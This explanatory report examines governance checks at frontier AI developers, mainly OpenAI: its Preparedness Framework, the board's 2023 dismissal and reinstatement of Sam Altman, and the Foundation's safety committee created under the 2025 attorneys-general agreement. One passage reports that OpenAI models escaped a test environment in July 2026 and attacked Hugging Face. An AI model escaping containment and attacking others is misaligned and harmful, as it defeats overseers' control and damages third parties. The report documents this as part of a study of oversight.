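# Internal checks and balances within frontier AI developers and between developers and government

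## What a check is and which decisions need one

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The few such companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their executives make decisions with consequences far outside the company, such as whether to build a more capable model, who gets to use it, and whether an army may buy it. Checks and balances are arrangements that let someone other than the decision-maker say no. Some are inside the company, such as a board of directors, a committee or a body of trustees, and others are outside it, such as a regulator or a court. A developer can also act as a check on a government by refusing its requests.

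Company law already contains a system of this kind, because shareholders, directors and managers hold different powers over one another. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought it inadequate because they expected the profit motive to be a poor safeguard against the risks of AI, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). They built unusual structures to shield their boards from investors. People still disagree about whether such structures hold up, and the dispute intensified in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

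### The decisions at stake

Building, or training, a frontier model takes weeks or months on a very large number of chips. Somebody has to decide to start a training run, but it then continues by default. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed changing this for reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers set a model tasks and reward success. It argued that any frontier run of this type should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

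Once a model works, the company may start using it internally. This internal deployment often comes well before customers get access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Outsiders can easily miss internal deployment because it needs no launch date and draws no press coverage.

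Public release is the decision everybody sees, and it is partly irreversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can't take back the copies other people have downloaded.

Under company law, a sale to armed forces is a contract like any other. Managers negotiate it, and the board considers it if it is large or politically sensitive enough. The worry is what one particular buyer will do with the model, which is different from the worry about release.

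Developers also set their own safety rules in safety frameworks, which are published documents on the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

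The company that writes such rules can rewrite them. OpenAI was doing so in August 2026, after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. The rewrite itself broke no promise, because OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Still, the rules were open for revision just as they were starting to bind. The 2025 text also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

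In an ordinary company, the chief executive or someone the chief executive has picked makes these decisions, with the board involved in the largest. OpenAI explicitly gives "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, all final decisions on matters its framework covers, including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept any remaining risk. Changes to the framework go through the same procedure.

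### What company law provides

In a typical corporation, the shareholders elect the directors and can remove them, and the directors appoint the chief executive, who runs the business, and can dismiss him or her. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists hiring and firing senior managers among the tasks of a startup's board, along with approving budgets and pay and advising on whether to sell the company. A chief executive cannot dismiss a director but can influence the board in other ways. Many chief executives are directors themselves, and their staff prepare much of what the other directors read. Venture capital firms usually want board seats in return for financing a startup, so some of the directors supervising its chief executive are there to protect an investment.

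Directors owe duties of care and loyalty, which roughly means that they must inform themselves before they decide and must not put their own interests first. In an ordinary corporation they owe these duties to the shareholders, who can vote them out or sue. But under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Even in an ordinary company, therefore, a director has decent legal protection whether they vote to delay a model on safety grounds or to release it.

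Some companies issue shares with extra votes, which can give a chief executive control over the board that is meant to oversee him. Suppose a founder holds 10 per cent of the shares at ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. For every 100 shares, the founder has 100 votes and the others have 90. If the founder is also chief executive, the board can still formally dismiss him, but he can then elect another board. A founder with a majority of votes can also hold a company to its public mission against investors who would rather drop it, if he chooses to use his votes that way.

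A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. In practice, the form mostly permits directors to protect the public and does little to make them do so. In Delaware only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only those who own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth. Customers, neighbours and other members of the public cannot sue, and courts defer to the directors on how to strike the balance. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites scholars who therefore doubt that the statute could hold directors to account if they sacrificed the public's interests.

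A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Typically, only the directors and the state's attorney general can sue over a breach of those duties. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, donors cannot. If the directors all agree, enforcement therefore depends on the attorney general, who has many other responsibilities.

### Checks, advice and transparency

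A check is a person or body that can refuse, delay or reverse another's decision, or remove whoever made it. Much of what developers describe as oversight includes none of these powers.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group provides advice. This group of company leaders reviews test results, judges whether the safeguards are adequate and recommends what to do. Leadership can reject the recommendation or decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November 2026 provide transparency. Their role is to observe and report, and researchers interviewed by Boise State Public Radio for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that even their observation had narrow limits. Advice and transparency are useful because a board that can stop a release can do little with that power if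 nobody tells it what the tests found. But neither is enough unless it reaches someone with the power to refuse.

Formal power is what the governing documents allow a body to do, and effective power is what it can carry out in practice, with its members still in their seats afterwards. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman but turned out to lack the effective power. Staff and suppliers can have effective power without formal power. No charter gives a cloud provider a vote on who runs its customer, yet Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to Microsoft's servers.

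### Five questions to ask of any check

1. Can it stop the decision?
2. Does it learn of the matter in time?
3. Can those it checks remove it, or starve it of money and staff?
4. What does using the power cost?
5. Has it ever used the power?

A board's power to stop a decision depends partly on whether its consent is required beforehand or it can only reverse the decision afterward. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive decides, and the board may then reverse the decision or order a different course. If the board does nothing, the decision stands. If the board's consent were required beforehand, the decision could not proceed until the board approved it. The difference matters little for a training run, which the board can halt a week later, but a great deal for published weights, which cannot be recalled.

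A board with ample formal power can still fail as a check if it doesn't learn about problems in time. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company's leadership briefs it on safety evaluations for major releases, which the board would probably hear about anyway. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, describes a circular arrangement in an earlier version of OpenAI's safety framework. The board is supposed to counterbalance the chief executive, but it relies for its information on groups whose members the chief executive controls. If the advisory group decides that a risk its testers have found isn't a real problem, it can recommend taking no action. The 2025 version lets the committee demand reports, but the committee has to know what to ask for, and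 leadership still appoints the advisory group.

Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and leadership decides whether to renew them. Caputo contrasts this with the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed by a president only for cause. The Fed also funds itself from interest on securities it owns instead of asking Congress for money. Caputo proposes something similar inside AI companies. The board would ratify appointments to the safety teams, their members would have protection against dismissal, and a separate fund would pay for the teams regardless of the company's growth.

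Using a power can have drawbacks for both the company and the people who use it. The company loses time and computing capacity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. Constantin put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Directors who dismiss a popular chief executive risk a walkout, angry investors and the loss of their own seats, so a board can perhaps use that power only once. Ordering another round of tests is much less risky for directors, so a board is more likely to do it.

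When nobody has used a power to check executives, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it works. Executives may behave well because the power exists, or it might fail the first time someone tried to use it. When a company does stop a project, it also matters who made the decision. OpenAI says that it paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If the chief executive made those decisions, they are welcome evidence of caution at the top, but a less cautious successor could decide the opposite under the same rules.

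### Does structure help at all?

OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, are both meant to limit the influence of profit and the power of the chief executive. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), published less than three weeks after Altman's dismissal, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita doubted that they would restrain the profit motive. As Caputo summarises the argument, any internal team or committee will eventually fail unless some power rooted in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. Tallarita concluded that clever company design "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", as quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

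This draws on an older theory of "amoral drift" by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, which Tallarita was the first to apply to AI companies. If a listed company forgoes some profit to avoid polluting, a bidder who intends to pollute can offer shareholders a higher price. Each small shareholder might prefer a clean company but sells anyway, because one shareholder's decision will not settle the outcome. The directors anticipate this and have the company pollute first, so that the bidder has nothing more to offer. Many directors also believe that they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without a bidder. Hart and Zingales suggest protective clauses in the charter, shares with extra votes, and boards modelled on those of charitable foundations, all of which move power away from dispersed shareholders.

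*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people when they weakened their shareholders. Both companies pay for scarce talent and computing partly in equity, because startups have little else to pay with. This creates "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who want profits as much as any investor does and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, and the value of its employees' shares rose with it. If the argument is right, a counterweight to the chief executive is not enough, because the staff and the main supplier may side with the chief executive. The chapter presents its reading of the 2023 events as speculation, and one episode at one company is weak evidence for a general rule.

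Caputo, however, concludes from the same episode that a weak structure should be strengthened. He agrees with Tallarita that outside regulation would still be necessary, and Tallarita grants that good corporate governance can help during the transition to public rules. Some evidence comes from Europe, where foundation-controlled companies are fairly common. The research that the Harvard chapter reviews finds them reasonably profitable and apparently good for society, especially where the foundation's directors keep some distance from management and think of themselves as the owners. It is unclear how far these findings apply to companies that need as much capital as AI developers do.

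Fan and Nguyen propose amending the law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. The requirement would prevent a chief executive from abolishing the committee, which could happen if the company had set it up by choice. But its members would still be directors who depend on whoever elects the board for their seats, and much of what they knew about a model would still come from the people who built it.

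## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night, they had agreed to reinstate him, and most of them had agreed to leave the board. Outside lawyers later concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, so the reversal had little to do with limits on their legal authority.

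### The board and its powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a commercial company because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, which OpenAI (2019) called "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, set at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and the nonprofit would own any returns above the limit. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

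The founders tried to keep financial interests from influencing the board's decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Microsoft was the most important investor, but it had no vote on the board. As Fan and Nguyen point out, it provided much of its investment as cloud computing instead of cash, so OpenAI depended on it for computing as well as money.

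The board had eight members in 2019 and six by November 2023. Three were co-founders of OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independent directors, the smallest possible majority of the board, dismissed Altman at a meeting that Brockman did not attend.

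### From Friday to Tuesday night

In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said a board review had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered the board's work and that the directors no longer had confidence in him, but gave no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected him to stay on as an employee. Brockman resigned the same day. Three others also left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft had learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did.

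By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and he spent the weekend in talks with the company. The talks failed, and on Sunday the board replaced Murati as chief executive with Emmett Shear, who had previously run the streaming service Twitch.

The remaining directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed these talks under oath in 2026 and said he had not been keen on the idea, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner has publicly disputed his recollection that the other directors supported the merger, Marketing AI Institute reports.

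On Monday, 20 November, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. OpenAI's employees then published a letter to the board, threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men, appointed new independent directors and stepped down. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

The number of signatures rose during the day, which is probably why accounts differ. Tech Monitor (2023) counted 505 out of 700 employees, and Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700. By the end of Monday the figure was 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever had both signed. Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, which left three directors still resisting the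 staff's demands.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither would sit on the board for now. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new three-member board with former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

### Why a valid power failed

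The directors controlled OpenAI's legal entities, but most of the value lay in the employees who knew how to build the models and in computers that belonged to Microsoft. Although the employees had signed documents accepting that they might lose their stakes for the sake of the mission, they had not promised to stay.

Mass resignations are normally hard to organise, because each person has to find another job without knowing who else will leave. Microsoft, which already held licences to OpenAI's technology, solved that problem by offering to hire everyone to work under Altman. Once a few hundred employees had signed the letter threatening to resign, the rest had to consider what their jobs would be worth in a nearly empty company, so even someone with no strong opinion of Altman could sensibly sign.

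Employees also had money at stake. TIME reported that they held valuable equity, and a pending sale that would let them turn some of it into cash would fail if the company collapsed. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because people who wanted to protect their shares and people who believed in Altman both had reason to sign the letter. Sutskever's stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025, but he testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. He said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

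The directors had prepared very little to counter this. The law firm WilmerHale, reviewing the affair for the new board, found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Even Murati, whom they chose to replace him, pressed them for a fuller justification. She testified in 2026 that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

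Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct and sent it only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. If Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear", Sutskever said in October 2025, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. The directors therefore had a reason not to consult Microsoft or the senior staff, since somebody might well have told Altman. But this can't explain why they withheld their reasons for dismissing him after the announcement, when he already knew. The staff had to decide whom to believe from a short press statement.

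The directors could still have held out and let the employees leave. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent, according to Sutskever. Her reply follows from the way the founders had designed OpenAI, even if it sounds reckless. A board with a duty to humanity can in principle let its company collapse, and OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would merge with a like-minded organisation even if investors got nothing. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

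The stronger objection to holding out is that the work would have continued at Microsoft, an ordinary company with no nonprofit board above it. Altman and most of the staff would have moved there, and the directors would have kept authority only over what remained of OpenAI.

### What the directors had against Altman

WilmerHale began its review in December 2023, interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings, the directors dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust between him and them, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or what it told investors and customers. The review also found that their public statement had given their reasons accurately and that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".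 The new board then expressed full confidence in him and gave him back his board seat.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders cannot compare the summary with the evidence. The board that commissioned the review also existed because of the settlement with Altman. Still, the summary confirmed his opponents' account of their motives, which is unlikely if it was written purely to protect him. Taylor also told reporters that the review had found they acted in good faith.

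Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement, quoted in part in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

More detail came out under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, a trial held in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the board in 2018 and later started a rival AI company, had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed that they had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose, and he wanted both men removed. His lawyers spent a good deal of time on the events of 2023 because they wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy.

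Toner testified that the directors were reacting to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to any single cause. Her clearest example, reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, was that the board learned from social media about the launch of ChatGPT, the company's most important product. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, also recalled the board's "extreme concern" that the company was releasing ChatGPT without telling the directors. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

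McCauley, who had been on the board since 2018, described a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things and had sometimes deceived her, although she had wanted him to stay. Altman rejected all this and told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

Some of the many witnesses against Altman were repeating one another. Sutskever said that most, perhaps all, of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. The memo also claimed that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, apparently after hearing it from another executive, and Sutskever never checked it with that executive. Asked about a similar claim concerning Brockman, he said that verifying it "didn't occur to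 me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. The ChatGPT example is firsthand, since Toner was describing what the board itself had or hadn't been told.

Testimony from Murati complicates the review's finding that safety was not the issue. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same incident, but under questioning he admitted that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

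The review and this testimony can both be right. The directors may have had no concerns about the safety of any particular product and still have concluded that they could not rely on what Altman told them. If a board learns about safety tests largely from the chief executive and his staff, being unable to rely on him is arguably a worse problem than an unsafe product, because the board could not know when a product was unsafe.

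The court never decided whether the directors were right to dismiss the chief executive. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Even a full verdict might not have settled whether the directors were right, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose. The case then headed to appeal.

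### A failed check, or a justified revolt?

Fan and Nguyen treat the episode as the failure of a check. Investors and employees who feared for the company's stability forced the board to give way, and in their view this made it harder for anyone to impose safeguards on OpenAI afterwards. They assume that safety was at stake, which the review contradicts, but much of their argument holds without that assumption. If staff and a supplier can reverse a dismissal over honesty, they can probably reverse one over a dangerous model too. The employees might have reacted differently if the directors had published evidence of danger, but the directors gave them no evidence at all.

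Another reading is that the employees were the check. OpenAI's directors answered to almost nobody outside the boardroom. They had used their greatest power, dismissing the chief executive, without hearing from him and partly on second-hand evidence. Fan and Nguyen themselves question how independent the directors were. D'Angelo was developing a chat platform that arguably competed with OpenAI's products, and Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members are preoccupied with the long-term risks of AI. If the board was making a serious mistake, the staff were almost the only people who could stop it within days.

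The employees had good reason to complain about how the board acted, and the review later made many of the same criticisms. But most employees can't have known whether Altman had misled the directors, because very few people had seen the memo. By signing the letter, they in effect decided that question in his favour without anyone having examined it. They also signed within a day, with their jobs and savings at risk, so they were not well placed to judge his honesty.

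Testimony since then supports the directors' reasons for the dismissal better than the way they carried it out. A board that first learns of a major launch from social media cannot oversee much, and replacing a chief executive who keeps it uninformed is defensible. But the directors could have commissioned an outside inquiry first and acted on its findings, which they could then have shown to the staff and Microsoft.

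The risk was that Altman would use the time to change the board. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that, as Sutskever recalled, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. Without Toner, the directors who wanted to remove Altman would have had three of the board's five votes, including Sutskever's.

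Toner and McCauley later concluded that the problem went beyond their own board. In a 2024 *Economist* article quoted by TIME, they argued that self-regulation would be unenforceable without external oversight, especially under the pressure of immense profits. They were on the losing side and had an interest in blaming the system. But a regulator would have had an advantage over them because its orders could also have applied to Microsoft.

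## The OpenAI Foundation, its safety committee and two attorneys general

OpenAI's board could dismiss a chief executive without asking any public official, but it could not change the company's legal structure as freely. In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its commercial business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law in their states, negotiated with it for about a year. Under the agreement they reached in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and kept a safety committee that can stop a model's release.

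### Why two states had a say

In Delaware, where the founders incorporated OpenAI's nonprofit in 2015, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who usually can't sue its directors themselves. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California, a state law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of nonprofits from other states that do business in California, as OpenAI does. The memorandum of understanding between the California Department of Justice (2025) and OpenAI cites this law as its basis.

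OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to advise her. After she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed the company, it announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The new structure removed the cap on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, a large stake in the corporation. By September 2026 that stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI.

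Neither state formally approved the restructuring. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", and Bonta agreed not to object as long as the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and complete. Their leverage was presumably the threat of a long court case, which they could give up in exchange for promises that a judge might never have ordered, including some unrelated to safety. The first commitment in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed the headquarters alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets.

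### What OpenAI agreed to

The Foundation controls the commercial company through a special class of shares, called Class N. While it holds these shares, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. In the memorandum, the word "sole" applies to the power to appoint but not to the power to remove, so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors, although the Foundation would choose the replacements. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its stated mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

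Another condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", although directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance several interests. A director who votes to delay a profitable model for safety reasons therefore doesn't have to justify the cost to investors.

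It is much less clear that the rule would stop a director who wants to release the model. Outsiders cannot tell what a director had in mind, and someone can usually argue that a release serves humanity. OpenAI has made that argument itself. Altman and Pachocki, by then chief scientist, wrote that the safer future is one in which power is "broadly distributed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

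OpenAI has also shortened its mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured. This probably matters less in law than it sounds, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and says that that mission will not change. The memorandum also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first.

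The condition that most directly affects releases concerns the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which remains a committee of the Foundation. Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The committee oversees safety in model development and deployment. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model satisfies OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company also promised to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

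Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least one director besides the SSC's chair who did not sit on the company's board.

The remaining conditions keep the states informed. Foundation directors must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N shares or a move out of California. In that time the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto.

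Neither party can end the memorandum alone, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute over it. A public official can therefore enforce the agreement, whereas the law on public benefit corporations relies on large shareholders to sue. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

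### How a model gets released

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone he has chosen, decides whether to follow it. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can then intervene.

Suppose the tests show that a model is High in cybersecurity, the advisory group finds the safeguards adequate and Altman approves the release. Under the framework, the release goes ahead unless the board reverses his decision. But the memorandum's approval right suggests that the company needs the committee's consent first. The correct version is presumably in the contract between the Foundation and the company, which OpenAI has not published.

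The two documents may differ because they were written at different times. When Not For Private Gain examined the framework in September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework did not mention that OpenAI now had two entities with separate boards, or that the SSC could halt a release that the thresholds allowed.

The committee's powers are less clear before a model is ready for release. The framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, and the SSC also oversees development, but the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Blocking a release would not have prevented this. The committee might have been able to insist on a more secure test environment, but only if it knew that the existing one was weak. It is not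 publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data "prior to final review", which also delayed the model, and that there had been no pushback when it used its authority. His mention of a final review suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before OpenAI releases them, which fits the memorandum better than the framework.

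Kolter testified under oath that the committee had used its power to delay models more than once, which is more than most oversight bodies at AI companies can show. But outsiders don't know which models he meant, why the committee wanted more time or how long the delays lasted. The delays may have come before the restructuring, since the board gave the committee its authority in September 2024.

The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for delays that did OpenAI little harm. A delay that let a competitor launch first would be a much harder test of that authority.

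### Overlapping boards and no known staff

In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI had kept five and presumably kept another eight, for which there was little or no public evidence. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three: the duty to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the promise that independent directors would form a majority on the company's board. Two had deadlines still to come, and the last two had mixed or unclear results. The coalition wants stricter oversight, and several of its harsher judgments rest on inference. But the lack of public evidence is a fair complaint, because the commitments are supposed to protect the public.

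At the time of the coalition's assessment, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's main power is to appoint and remove the company's directors, so every Foundation director except Kolter would have been using it on themselves and their colleagues. The memorandum's remedy is annual training in the duties that directors owe to each board, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

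Some overlap is useful, because a director who attends the company's meetings is less likely to learn of a major launch from social media, as the 2023 board did. But one or two shared directors could pass on that information. Near-total overlap leaves the Foundation with few people who can review a decision they did not help make.

Many directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to the coalition. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, lists other conflicts, such as the $20 billion contract OpenAI agreed with Cerebras about two months after signing the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, a chip company. Altman is the only board member who works for OpenAI, so the company can still claim an independent majority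 under a narrow definition. Under the memorandum, directors whose relationships could compromise their judgment don't count as independent either, but the company's board decides who they are.

The coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The SSC consists of part-time directors. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the Foundation employed AI safety researchers. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research, so it would be unfair to conclude that he was denying the Foundation any oversight role, but the Foundation's home page also features its grant programmes most prominently.

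If the committee has no staff, the Foundation's directors are partly to blame. The memorandum obliges the company to supply the Foundation with people and resources free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about how much is reasonable. The board could therefore require the company to provide a team of analysts who report to the SSC.

The coalition also pointed out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security". This phrase sets the scope of both the committee's approval right and the directors' duty to ignore profit. It clearly covers the release of a model that could help people build weapons. It less clearly covers a sale to the armed forces, and the coalition asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It may or may not cover a decision to use less computing power for monitoring. If executives decide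 what the phrase covers, they also decide which matters need the committee's approval.

### A new director and a lawsuit

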